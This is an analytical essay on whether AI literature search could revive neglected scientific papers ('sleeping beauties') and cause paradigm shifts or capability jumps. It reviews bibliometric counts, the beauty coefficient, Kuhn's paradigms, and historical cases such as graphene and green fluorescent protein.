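# Could AI Trigger Paradigm Shifts by Reviving Neglected Scientific Ideas?

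## The argument and its terms

Scientists sometimes publish an idea that their field barely uses for decades and later comes to regard as important. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the best-known case. AI systems can now search and read far more of the scientific literature than any person could, so they might find neglected ideas sooner, and reviving one might change how a whole field works. AI research also has old, little-used ideas, and reviving one of them might make AI systems much more capable in a short time.

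A dormant idea is a published idea that a field later judges important but that few people used for years after it appeared. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Works in Progress, 2023) describes one example, the green fluorescent protein, which biologists now use to make chosen cells and molecules glow. Osamu Shimomura's group reported the protein, which comes from a jellyfish, in 1962, and Shimomura later admitted that he had known of no use for it. Biologists cloned its gene in 1992, and Martin Chalfie then had the idea of putting the gene into bacteria and worms as a marker. His 1994 paper cited Shimomura's work, and many other citations followed. In bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, a paper like Shimomura's is called a sleeping beauty because other papers cite it little for a long time and then heavily. The later paper whose citation draws attention to it, in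 this case Chalfie's, is called the prince.

The same essay ends with the hope that AI systems will revive many more such papers by searching the literature across disciplines. By early 2025 that had not visibly happened. In an exchange reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had more or less memorised the written record, had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. His complaint is now out of date, because in May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards this as a real conceptual advance, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can achieve an Einstein-style breakthrough. He adds that the system still combined ideas already in the mathematical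 literature. That is hardly a drawback for reviving old ideas, which also have to come from the existing literature.

### Five premises

The case that AI could trigger paradigm shifts in this way rests on five premises.

1. *Important ideas often lie dormant.* A handful of famous stories would not justify a search through millions of papers, so "often" matters here. Counts showing that long neglect followed by heavy use is very rare would weaken the premise. So would evidence that most apparent cases come from citation habits and that people had used the ideas all along.

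2. *Part of the delay comes from lack of attention, which better reading could cure.* Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, warn that at the present volume of publication researchers risk overlooking relevant work, duplicating it or taking up evidence late. But an idea can also wait for a complement, meaning something it needs before anyone can use it, such as an instrument, data, computing power or a theory. If specialists usually knew the idea and lacked the complement, faster reading would have gained them little.

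3. *AI can find such ideas and pick out the good ones.* Finding and picking are separate abilities. Researchers can check the picking with a time-sliced test, in which they give a method only papers from before a certain date and compare its predictions with later ones. Poor results there would count against the premise. A very low base rate (the share of all candidates that really have the property one is looking for) would hurt it too, because even a fairly accurate filter would then pass mostly worthless candidates.

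4. *A revived idea can change a field's paradigm.* One clear historical case would establish the possibility. The premise would still lose most of its interest if revived ideas nearly always entered their fields as handy tools, or if scientists usually came across the old paper only after they had made the change by another route.

5. *In AI research such a change could raise capabilities suddenly.* AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, sets out one line of reasoning for this, without endorsing it, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can.) If intelligence rests on something simple, people may discover it in very few steps, perhaps one, and since it is also valuable, each step should bring a very large gain. A record in which old methods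 paid off gradually, through years of engineering and growing computing power, would tell against the premise.

The argument is demanding because all five premises must hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If only the first three hold, AI could still save science a good deal of lost time without causing a paradigm shift.

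### Citations as a trace of use

Most of the systematic evidence on dormancy comes from citations, which are dated and easy to count but can either overstate or understate a paper's influence. Authors cite work that hardly affected them. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) reviews studies in which up to half of all citations were perfunctory, and reports a survey of 9,380 corresponding authors in which 54% of the sampled citations had little or no influence on the people who made them. Authors also use work that they do not cite. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) searched the full text of papers for discoveries credited by name without a reference to the publication behind them. For influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumbered the ordinary ones. Foundational ideas end up "undercited, without being underused".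 For example, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal components analysis, a way of condensing many variables into a few, appears from its citations to have been dormant until 2002. By then, according to Works in Progress, every basic statistics course taught the method. The beauty coefficient, a number that grows with the length of a paper's neglect and the height of its later citation peak, has the same problem because it is calculated from citations, so a paper with a high value is only a candidate until someone checks its history.

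### What a language model with search tools does

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It absorbs much of what the text contains, but imprecisely, so it may state a result correctly and attribute it to the wrong paper. Search tools partly make up for this. The model queries a search engine or a database of papers, reads the results, revises its queries, follows up references and writes an answer with its sources. Adamidi and colleagues note that such models can interpret requests in ordinary language and capture relationships of meaning. That should help particularly with old papers, which often use different words from those used today for the same thing. Some research teams also connect models to laboratory robots, so that the system can plan an experiment, have it carried out and form a new hypothesis from the result.

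AI literature-search tools have weaknesses that make dormant ideas hard to find. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani and Schultz (2026) had five AI tools search for the 102 articles on which a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume was based. Their advice to researchers includes checking whether older articles are missing, investigating where and why publishers' sites blocked the tool, and judging the importance of each article themselves. A dormant idea is in an older article, which may well be paywalled or never scanned, and the surrounding literature gives few signs that the idea matters.

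### Three kinds of revival

People use "revival" for achievements that make quite different demands on a machine.

Retrieval means finding a published result and recognising that it answers a current question. Suppose an engineer needs a coating that keeps salt from clogging a filter, and a Czech chemistry journal published the recipe in 1968, with measurements, for use in dairies. A model that connects the engineer's question to that article has done most of the job, since the result is complete and only needs checking. Re-derivation means reaching a known result again without using the earlier publication. It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two a model has done, because the old article may have been in its training data.

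Combination means joining findings from separate papers to reach an answer that no single paper contains. Imagine that some nutrition researchers find that a plant compound lowers the level of a certain protein in the blood, while kidney specialists, who never read nutrition journals, find that patients with a rare disease have too much of that protein. Together, the findings suggest a treatment. The information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for it is known as literature-based discovery. The search produces hypotheses, which may well be false, and the number of possible hypotheses is enormous, since a million findings make about 500 billion pairs. *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern's response to Patel's question, proposes a loop for working through them. One model takes two concepts at random and looks for a non-obvious link, a second model acts as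 critic and discards nearly everything, and whatever is left returns to the store for later pairings. Almost all combinations are useless, and the cost comes from discarding them. Gwern's rough upper bound for this background search is 20 times the cost of ordinary use.

An idea that once failed may deserve a new trial if the reason it failed no longer applies. For example, a laboratory might have abandoned a battery design in 1987 because the electrodes cracked after a few dozen charges, while a polymer now on the market would hold them together. The published record would show a failure, so somebody would have to work out why the design failed, notice that the problem can now be solved, and build the battery again. John Carmack, the video-game developer who turned to AGI research, makes this case for his new field in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from early 2023. He thinks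 some AI work from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s may be worth another look because researchers then lacked scale, working with one-megahertz computers instead of today's clusters of graphics processors. He also guessed that AGI was about half a dozen insights away. However, plenty of old ideas failed because they were wrong, and the papers that report them may look much like the papers that report ideas worth reviving.

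Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. A system that is excellent at retrieval may be bad at guessing which failures deserve a second attempt. All of these tasks, however, are less demanding than a test that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026. 张 reports that Hassabis suggested training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it would arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The model would have to produce the idea itself, whereas in a revival somebody has already had the idea, or at least its parts.

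### Kuhn's paradigms

The idea of a paradigm shift comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers in a mature science share theories, instruments, values and even some metaphysics, and Kuhn often called this whole set a paradigm. He also used the word more narrowly for model solutions that researchers follow in later work, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Researchers use these solutions to find new puzzles, to help solve them, and to judge the answers.

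Most research is normal science, which Kuhn likened to puzzle-solving. Researchers expect the puzzle to have a solution and have a fair idea of which methods will find it. An anomaly is a result that is hard to explain with these methods. Scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away where they can. Kuhn did not consider this a fault, because he thought that normal science makes progress only when the community is strongly committed to what it shares. Some anomalies are more serious, for instance because they cast doubt on an instrument that everyone relies on. When scientists widely lose confidence in what they share, the field is in crisis. The crisis may end in a revolution, in which the community replaces its shared methods, problems and standards with others, and this replacement is called a paradigm shift.

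On Kuhn's account, a good idea won't necessarily be adopted. He held that no rules settle how much an anomaly matters or which rival paradigm should win. A new paradigm also has to solve most of the anomalies that caused the crisis while keeping much of its predecessor's ability to solve problems, which would be hard for a single forgotten paper to do. Timing presumably matters too, because during normal science, scientists are likely to be unreceptive to a paper that conflicts with their shared assumptions, however quickly a machine finds it.

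### Paradigm shifts and capability jumps

A paradigm shift is a change in a scientific community, whereas a capability jump is a change in a measured trend, which someone could detect from test scores alone. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If an error rate has been falling by 2 percentage points a year and one new system cuts it by 20 points, the discontinuity is about ten years. The figure depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend, which is partly a matter of judgment.

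Image recognition underwent a large change of the first sort but only a modest one of the second. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label pictures, and mislabelled 16.4% of them. No other entry in the contest's first three years got below 25%. Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years. But AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates, from a trend of just two earlier contests, that the jump equalled three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on whether progress is measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal.

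Chess programs improved abruptly in 2008 without a paradigm shift. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the rating of the best program on a Swedish list jumped that year by the equivalent of four years' progress at the previous rate, amid otherwise regular progress. Programmers continued much as before, writing programs that searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions by hand-tuned rules.

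A revived idea in AI could also prove useful without any jump, through algorithmic progress. This means improvement in methods, which researchers measure by how much less computing is needed for the same performance. A method that halved the computing requirement every year for a decade would cut it about a thousandfold, but if the requirement had already been halving every year, the trend line would show nothing unusual.

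## How often papers are recognised late, and how late

Eugene Garfield founded the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. He collected cases of delayed recognition for more than two decades and then grew sceptical of them, as Mir and Ausloos (2025) recount in *Forsaking your own*. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, examined the citation histories of 450,000 articles from the index's 1980 volume and found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, that were rarely cited at first and heavily cited later. They concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22 million papers and called sleeping beauties, as papers recognised late are known, "far from exceptional". Both findings can be right because the two teams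 defined delayed recognition differently.

### Counts with fixed thresholds

The figure of 60 comes from *Better Late Than Never?*, which Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs published a year earlier. They called a paper neglected if it had at most one citation in its first three years, and highly cited if by 2000 it had at least 50 citations and ten times its journal's average. When they extended the initial period to five years and allowed two citations in it, only 16 papers qualified. (The 2004 article attributes the 60 to a five-year period, which doesn't match the original study.) A simpler rule, 100 later citations whatever the journal, gave 77 papers with the three-year period and 29 with the five-year one. The count for a single year's papers therefore varied almost fivefold depending on the definition.

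The team also had only 21 years of citations, so a paper from 1980 that became important in 2010 would count as forgotten. So would Mendel's paper, which was recognised only after 34 years.

Anthony van Raan, who coined the term sleeping beauty, set thresholds for three quantities in *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004). Length of sleep is how many years a paper is neglected, from five to ten in his data. Depth of sleep is its average number of citations a year during that time, which is at most one for a deep sleep and between one and two for a lighter one. Awakening intensity is its citation rate over the next four years. Among about a million papers from 1988, he found 48 that had a deep sleep of ten years and then received more than 20 citations in four years. Another 311 did the same after a lighter sleep.

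From many such counts he fitted an equation for the number of sleeping beauties N, given the length of sleep s, the number of citations during it c_s and the number after it c_w:

$$N \sim s^{-2.7}\, c_s^{2.5}\, c_w^{-6.6}$$

By this equation, doubling the length of neglect cuts the number of papers by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the number of citations after the awakening cuts it almost a hundredfold. Small changes in the definition of a sleeping beauty therefore greatly change how many papers qualify.

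In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) applied 72 combinations of citation thresholds to physics papers. Among papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years, 389 averaged at least 5 a year over the next ten. Of these, 41 averaged at least 10 a year, 7 averaged at least 20, and none averaged 50 or more.

Raw citation counts are also hard to compare across fields, since biomedical authors cite far more than mathematicians. Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, therefore compared each paper's citations every year with the average for its field. Among 5.4 million articles from 1980 to 1990, they found 315 that stayed below 0.4 times the average until shortly before a late peak, and then rose above 1.6 times the average. Papers with an early burst of citations and then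 a decline were almost seven times as common.

The highest rate comes from a study of medical research, *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019). It used a lenient definition, under which a paper had to average at most one citation a year for five years, then at least five a year for the next five.

| Count | Papers examined | Early neglect | Later citation | Number | Per 10,000 |
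|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | 450,000 from 1980 | at most 1 citation in 3 years | at least 50, and 10 times the journal's average, by 2000 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | the same | at most 2 citations in 5 years | the same | 16 | 0.4 |
| van Raan | about 1 million from 1988 | at most 1 a year for 10 years | more than 20 in 4 years | 48 | 0.5 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | 5.4 million from 1980–1990 | below 0.4 times the field's average | a late peak above 1.6 times the average | 315 | 0.6 |
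| van Raan and Winnink | 6.8 million in medicine, 1980–2007 | at most 1 a year for 5 years | at least 5 a year for 5 years | 5,247 | 7.7 |

At a million papers a year, even these low rates would give between 40 and 800 late successes for every year of publication, which is enough to be worth looking for if the papers are important.

How much these papers matter is less clear. Van Raan and Winnink looked at how highly cited the medical sleeping beauties published in 2000 became. Of those with a five-year sleep, 57% reached the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers, and almost all reached the top quarter. Of those with a ten-year sleep, only 12% reached the top tenth. Most of these papers became useful references, but few can have been as important as Mendel's.

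### The beauty coefficient

Ke and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's choice of thresholds. Plot a paper's yearly citations against its age, and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. The beauty coefficient B adds up how far the actual citations fall short of that line, and it gives more weight to the shortfall in years with few citations. Write c_t for the number of citations at age t, and t_m for the age at which yearly citations peak. Then

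$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)},\qquad \ell_t=\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0$$

where ℓ_t is the height of the line at age t.

Suppose a paper has no citations in its first year and peaks at 20 citations a year at age 10, so the line rises by 2 a year. If nobody cites the paper before the peak, the shortfalls are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18. Dividing each by 1 and adding them up gives B = 90. If the paper instead gets 5 citations a year from age 1 to age 9, the shortfalls run from −3 to 13 and add up to 45. Dividing by 5 gives B = 9.

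A few early citations can lower B sharply. With one citation a year before the peak, B would be 81, but with two it would be 36. An author who cited their own paper twice a year instead of once could therefore cut its score by more than half, even if nobody else had noticed the paper.

For a paper with no citations at all before its peak, the sum simplifies to

$$B=\frac{c_{t_m}(t_m-1)}{2}$$

A paper that peaks at 10 citations a year at age 50 has the same B (245) as one that peaks at 49 citations a year at age 11, so B alone doesn't determine the delay.

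For the delay, Ke and colleagues define a separate quantity, the awakening time t_a. It is the age at which the citation curve lies farthest from the straight line, measured at right angles to the line:

$$t_a=\arg\max_{t\le t_m}\frac{\left|(c_{t_m}-c_0)\,t-t_m c_t+t_m c_0\right|}{\sqrt{(c_{t_m}-c_0)^2+t_m^2}}$$

In both versions of the example, the formula puts the awakening at age 9, the last year before citations jump to 20. In the version without early citations, that is a year before anyone cites the paper, so awakening dates are approximate.

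### Why "rare" and "not exceptional" are compatible

Ke and colleagues computed B for 22,379,244 papers in the Web of Science, a database that covers most research fields, and for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. Most values are low. In the Web of Science, about 1% of papers have a B above 33, about 0.1% are above 90, and 1,000 papers are at 318 or more, with a maximum of 11,600. The example paper with ten uncited years and a peak of 20 would be almost exactly at the cutoff for the top 0.1%, while the version with 5 early citations a year would be far below the cutoff for the top 1%.

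The number of papers falls smoothly as the degree of delayed recognition rises, with no gap or bump separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. This is what the team meant by calling sleeping beauties not exceptional. Similarly, people over two metres tall are rare, but no natural boundary separates them from people of 1.95 metres. Glänzel and Garfield found few papers above their threshold, and would have found more with a lower one. Van Raan made the same point in 2004, when he noted that his own equation described a continuous distribution.

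A smooth distribution might result from chance alone. Ke and colleagues tested this on the physics journals with two baseline models.

In the reshuffling model, a program repeatedly picks two citations at random and swaps the papers they point to, unless the swap would make a paper cite a later one. Every paper keeps its total number of citations, but their timing becomes random. The highest B this produced was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. As the literature grows, there are more papers that each new citation could go to, so an old paper's citations tend to dwindle in the reshuffled histories.

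The other model uses preferential attachment, the tendency of well-cited papers to attract further citations. Papers enter the simulation year by year, and the probability that a new paper cites an older one is proportional to one plus the number of citations the older paper already has. Citations then rise slowly, because each one makes further citations more likely. But a neglected paper lacks this advantage, and older papers that have it are more likely to be cited. The simulated values of B cover a much smaller range than the real ones and stop at a clear maximum.

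So neither random timing nor popularity explains the long tail. Something must have led many researchers to the same old paper within a few years. However, the baselines are simple, and the team left open whether a model that also included how papers age and differ in quality would do better.

### Percentiles mistaken for frequencies

The distribution of B is continuous, so there is no natural threshold for counting sleeping beauties. In the 2015 study, Ke's team chose the top 0.1% of papers by B as a cut-off for comparing disciplines. This doesn't measure how common sleeping beauties are, because the group would make up 0.1% of papers whatever their citation histories. Others have still drawn estimates of frequency from the study. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) treats the 0.1% as a frequency and calls it ten times what Glänzel and Garfield suggested.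 Works in Progress puts the increase over van Raan's estimate at 100-fold or more.

The largest count of sleeping beauties in this literature, 36,847 papers, also follows from how they were defined. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* (Miura, Asatani and Sakata, 2021) started from 73 million documents in the Scopus database, kept the 5% with the most citations for their field and year, and defined the 1% of these with the highest B as sleeping beauties. Because this cutoff is a fixed percentage, the count would have been the same even if researchers had recognised every important paper at once.

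The value of B at their cut-off is 72.83, roughly what a paper would score if it had no citations for ten years and then peaked at 16 a year. About one in a hundred highly cited papers scores at least that high. This rate is still low, but it is better evidence on whether *important* ideas often lie dormant than the rates per 10,000 papers of every kind, most of which are not considered important. Of the highly cited papers, 46% had a B of zero or less, so their citations had come early or had climbed at least as steadily as the straight line.

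Miura and colleagues preferred B partly because, they say, it depends only on the shape of the citation curve and would not change if all the citation numbers doubled. In the worked example, this is true only for the paper with early citations. Doubling its 5 citations a year and peak of 20 gives 10 a year and a peak of 40. The shortfalls then add up to 90, and dividing by 10 gives 9, the same B as before. For the paper without early citations, the peak doubles to 40 but the early years stay at zero. The shortfalls are still divided by 1, so B rises from 90 to 180.

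The claim therefore fails for years without citations, of which a sleeping beauty has many. Of two equally neglected papers, the one that later succeeds in a field where papers cite more heavily will have the higher B. The team adjusted for field and year when it selected the highly cited papers, but ranking them by B afterwards reintroduces part of the bias.

A more recent count has a related problem. In *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 733,648 physics records from 1892 to 2011 and report that 33.42% of highly cited papers faced significant delays. This does not establish that a third of important physics lay dormant, which would strongly support the premise. They do not state how high B must be to count as significant, and they treat B as a measure of the time to recognition. Since B also rises with the height of the citation peak, highly cited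 papers will tend to score higher even when they waited no longer than others. They also conclude that "most" high-impact research meets with delay, although their own figure is about a third.

Rankings within one discipline use the term "sleeping beauty" even more loosely, because some paper always comes top and a few slow years may be enough to put it there. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) takes the 300 statistics papers with the highest yearly citation peaks and ranks them by B. Its examples of sleeping beauties are the papers that introduced the lasso (1996), a method for choosing the variables in a statistical model, and the false discovery rate (1995), a way of limiting false positives when running many tests.

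### How long the neglect lasts

The best-known delays are those of the 15 papers with the highest B in the whole Web of Science. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces ranks first and awakened in 2002. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide ranks second and awakened in 2007. The 15 papers took 46 to 101 years to go from publication to awakening, with a median of 67.

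The figure of 67 years should not be taken as typical, because these 15 papers were selected from 22 million by a measure that increases with the length of neglect.

The awakening dates are also suspiciously close together. The papers appeared between 1901 and 1958, yet 13 of the 15 awakened between 1994 and 2007. This is probably partly because the data end in 2011 and the literature was largest in the final years, when a paper could reach the highest citation peak and hence the highest B. The awakening year also depends on the database. For the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, it is 1994 in the Web of Science but 1987 when counting only citations from the American Physical Society's journals.

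Among papers recognised late, delays of five to ten years are common and delays of several decades are rare. Van Raan and Winnink found 1,568 medical papers published from 1998 to 2002 that took off after five years of neglect, and 194 that took off after ten. For papers from 1980 to 1984, which they could follow for longer, the numbers were 291 after five years, 75 after ten, 49 after fifteen, 26 after twenty and 35 after twenty-five. The last two figures are too small to show whether the decline levels off, and the same paper can be counted under neighbouring periods of neglect.

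Neglected papers also become less likely to be recognised as time passes. Van Raan concluded this in 2004, and his later table of physics papers allows a direct comparison. Of the papers that had averaged at most one citation a year for five years, about 12 in 10,000 averaged at least five a year over the next ten. Of those that had been cited that little for ten years, about 4 in 10,000 did. The two groups cover slightly different years of publication. Van Raan also found that the length of neglect mattered less for papers that were cited more often during it.

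This decline has two possible explanations, with opposite consequences for a machine that searches old papers. Other researchers may pick out the good papers early, so that the ones left after ten years are mostly worthless. Or researchers may seldom look at papers more than a few years old, so that good ones could remain undiscovered. The counts fit either explanation, and the truth may well be a mixture of the two.

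Easier access may already have helped. The share of medical papers that took off after five years of neglect doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, then stopped rising. In 2007 it was about the same as twenty years before. Van Raan and Winnink suggest that better worldwide access to publications ended the increase. They did not test this, and a roughly constant fraction of papers still became sleeping beauties afterwards.

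### What the counts miss

Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components is one of several papers with a very high B whose ideas were never dormant. Ronald Fisher's 1922 paper on what is now Fisher's exact test, a way of checking whether two classifications are related, has an awakening year of 2006. But according to Works in Progress, analysts used the test routinely throughout the twentieth century. The 1949 paper by Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam on the Monte Carlo method, which uses random sampling to solve problems too complex for exact calculation, has an awakening year of 2004. Physicists at Los Alamos had developed the method in the 1940s to calculate how neutrons spread in a nuclear weapon, and it later influenced many other fields.

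These three papers are among the ten with the highest B in statistics. Principal components appear twice in the data of Ke and colleagues, because Harold Hotelling's 1933 paper on the technique is among their sleeping beauties in the social sciences. That list also includes John Watson's 1913 manifesto for behaviourism, with an awakening year of 1968. By then behaviourism had dominated American psychology for decades, so the idea was hardly neglected. It is difficult to say how many other cases are false, because spotting them takes someone who knows the field's history.

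Miura and colleagues found that the growth in citations had gone to recent papers and had not raised the average for older ones. Cases such as Pearson's must therefore come from some change in habits other than modern authors citing more of everything. Works in Progress suggests that it may have been luck, with one paper happening to cite him and others copying the reference.

Databases and criteria can also give conflicting results for a single paper. In September 2025, Mir and Ausloos looked up the 1980 essay in which Garfield first used the term "delayed recognition". They found 45 citations in Scopus, 93 in the Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar. The essay was a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, with a sleep of 28 years, but not by Garfield's. He required a paper to have at most ten citations at age ten and ten times as many at age twenty, and he included self-citations. His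 essay had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them his own. It has two beauty coefficients, about 160 and 145, because its yearly citations reached the same peak in 2018 and 2023.

In 2004, when Garfield and Glänzel published their sceptical article, the essay had ten citations from other people. Anyone counting then would have classed it with the papers that nobody ever takes up. The most serious gap in the evidence is that a valuable paper nobody has found looks the same in citation data as a worthless one, so the recorded sleeping beauties include only those that somebody eventually found.

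Many papers have never been cited. Of the papers published in 1980, 21.5% had no citations by the end of 2000, according to Glänzel and colleagues. Ke's team used Web of Science data containing 35.2 million papers and left out the 12.8 million that had never been cited. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) likewise computes its index of delayed recognition only for papers with at least one citation.

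Ke and colleagues argue that a longer observation period would not change their distribution much, because most papers reach their citation peak early, and nearly 90% had already dropped to less than half of that peak. This argument is reasonable for most papers but weaker for the ones of interest here, because a future sleeping beauty may also start with a small early peak and then decline.

Van Raan thinks that little of value remains among unnoticed papers. He told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority of them will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". He is very likely right about the majority, but a small valuable minority could still outnumber all the known cases. Suppose that 100 papers from a given year are eventually recognised. If they are half of the neglected papers that deserve recognition, another 100 remain undiscovered, but if they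 are one in a hundred, 9,900 do. Nobody can tell from citation counts alone which is true.

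## Why good ideas lie unused

An AI system that reads the literature can revive a neglected idea only if someone is already able to use it. For a past case, we can ask whether a reader who knew every paper published up to a given year could have used the idea. If so, the idea lay unused because it was overlooked. If not, it lacked something else it needed, such as an instrument or a theory, and better reading would not have helped.

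The reason an idea lies unused can change over time. Suppose a chemist publishes a recipe in 1950, a machine that makes the product useful comes onto the market in 1990, and manufacturers adopt the recipe in 1995. Better reading of the literature could have eliminated only the last five years of that 45-year delay.

The test doesn't distinguish neglected ideas from rejected ones. Scientists sometimes reject an idea they know and have the means to use. The test counts such cases as a lack of attention because the imagined reader could have used the idea, but a machine that pointed it out again would give the field no new information.

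### The proposed causes

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published an article on scientists' resistance to discoveries. In its subtitle, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg quotes in an email to a colleague, *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), Barber complains that this resistance had not received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological opposition. According to Mir and Ausloos, Barber traced it to prevailing theories, professional specialisation and the low standing of some discoverers. The sociologist Stephen Cole found in 1970 that a paper's quality determined its reception, although the author's reputation also had some effect.

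The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in 1972 that some discoveries are premature. UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* reports that he defined a claim as premature if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 discovery that genes are made of DNA. Stent pointed out that H. J. Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, later wrote an essay on the gene's nature without mentioning Avery or DNA. Stent also thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. This position has some merit, since many claims that fit nothing else are wrong.

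In the test's terms, a premature idea lacks a complement, the theory or evidence that would connect it to the rest of science. But whether an idea is premature by Stent's definition depends on who is trying to connect it. A connection that takes forty steps might be too long for any human specialist but manageable for a machine.

Some good ideas lie unused because they were published in obscure places, a problem that better search could fix. According to Works in Progress, scientists in the early twentieth century often had trouble getting hold of journals. But many known sleeping beauties appeared in prominent journals. Of the 15 papers with the highest beauty coefficients in the list by Ke and colleagues, four came out in *Physical Review* and two in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. When the team grouped strongly delayed papers by type of journal, the category that includes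 *Nature* and *Science* ranked third. This evidence is biased, however, because a paper in an obscure journal is less likely to be in the database or to be rediscovered.

Crowding may hide papers even in good journals. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, by an immunologist, summarises the argument of Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), who analysed 90 million papers. They argue that as a field publishes more, new papers make less of an impression on it and the established canon becomes harder to challenge. An AI reader would help if the problem is that nobody can read everything, but it would help less if researchers cite well-known papers because everyone else does.

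*Delayed Recognition* (Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko, 2021) collects eight causes from earlier work: information overload, authors' modest communication skills, too little promotion, conflict with existing theory and data, the author's place in the hierarchy, multiple discovery, the management of scientific institutions, and conservative establishments. Most are social. The list does not include missing instruments, and the best-known case histories suggest that this is a serious omission.

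### What the famous cases were waiting for

| Work | Published | Complement and its arrival | Took off | Years before the complement | Years after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | Bell's theorem (1964), then good enough optics (early 1980s) | 1987 or 1994, depending on the database | about 46 | about 6 or 13 |
| Wallace's theory of single layers of graphite | 1947 | a way to make such layers (2003) | 2003 | 56 | 0 |
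| Hummers and Offeman's recipe for graphite oxide | 1958 | the same (2003) | 2007 | 45 | 4 |
| Shimomura's group on the green fluorescent protein | 1962 | a clone of its gene (1992) | 1994 | 30 | 2 |

In all four cases, most of the wait came before the complement arrived, so better reading could have saved only a small part of it. The dates are approximate, and historians identify the complement in hindsight, when almost any discovery made shortly before an idea took off can look like the thing it needed.

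The paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen was widely noticed. It got a headline in the *New York Times* and started a debate between Einstein and Niels Bohr that lasted for the rest of their lives. The three physicists argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. According to the theory, two particles that have once interacted can remain linked, so that measuring one appears to affect the other at any distance. Einstein suspected that hidden variables, which the theory left out, determined the results. In 1964 John Bell showed that such variables would limit how strongly the two sets of measurements could agree, and that quantum mechanics predicts agreement beyond that limit. John Clauser and colleagues adapted this for real experiments in 1969. According to Works in Progress, the polarisers of the 1970s were too inefficient to be reliable, and experiments could not clearly rule out Einstein's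 hidden variables until better lasers became available in the early 1980s.

Bell's theorem required no new equipment. The imagined reader of 1940 could not have looked it up, but might in principle have worked it out. The missing complement for about 29 years was therefore a piece of reasoning. An AI system that only retrieved papers could not have shortened this part of the delay, but one that could do original theoretical work might have.

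Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, accounts for two of the rows. Philip Wallace calculated in 1947 how electrons would behave in such a layer, but nobody could make one until Andrei Geim and Konstantin Novoselov found a way. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) also describes five papers from 1951 to 1960 about how electrons hop between neighbouring ions in magnetic materials. Physicists returned to them in 1994, after a team at Siemens reported crystals whose electrical resistance changed greatly in a magnetic field at room temperature.

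Ke and colleagues found that physics papers on the same neglected topic tend to have very similar citation histories. If each paper had just been overlooked, we would expect people to rediscover them at different times. Their rediscovery at the same time suggests that something outside the papers changed, such as a new experiment, although a single new article that cited all the old ones could produce the same pattern.

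Green fluorescent protein is a less clear case than it looks in the table. Over 19 summers, researchers caught 85,000 jellyfish to obtain enough of the protein to study. Without the gene, they could not get other organisms to make the protein. But biologists had been able to clone genes since the 1970s, so a well-read person could have looked for the gene some years earlier if they had thought of using the protein as a marker.

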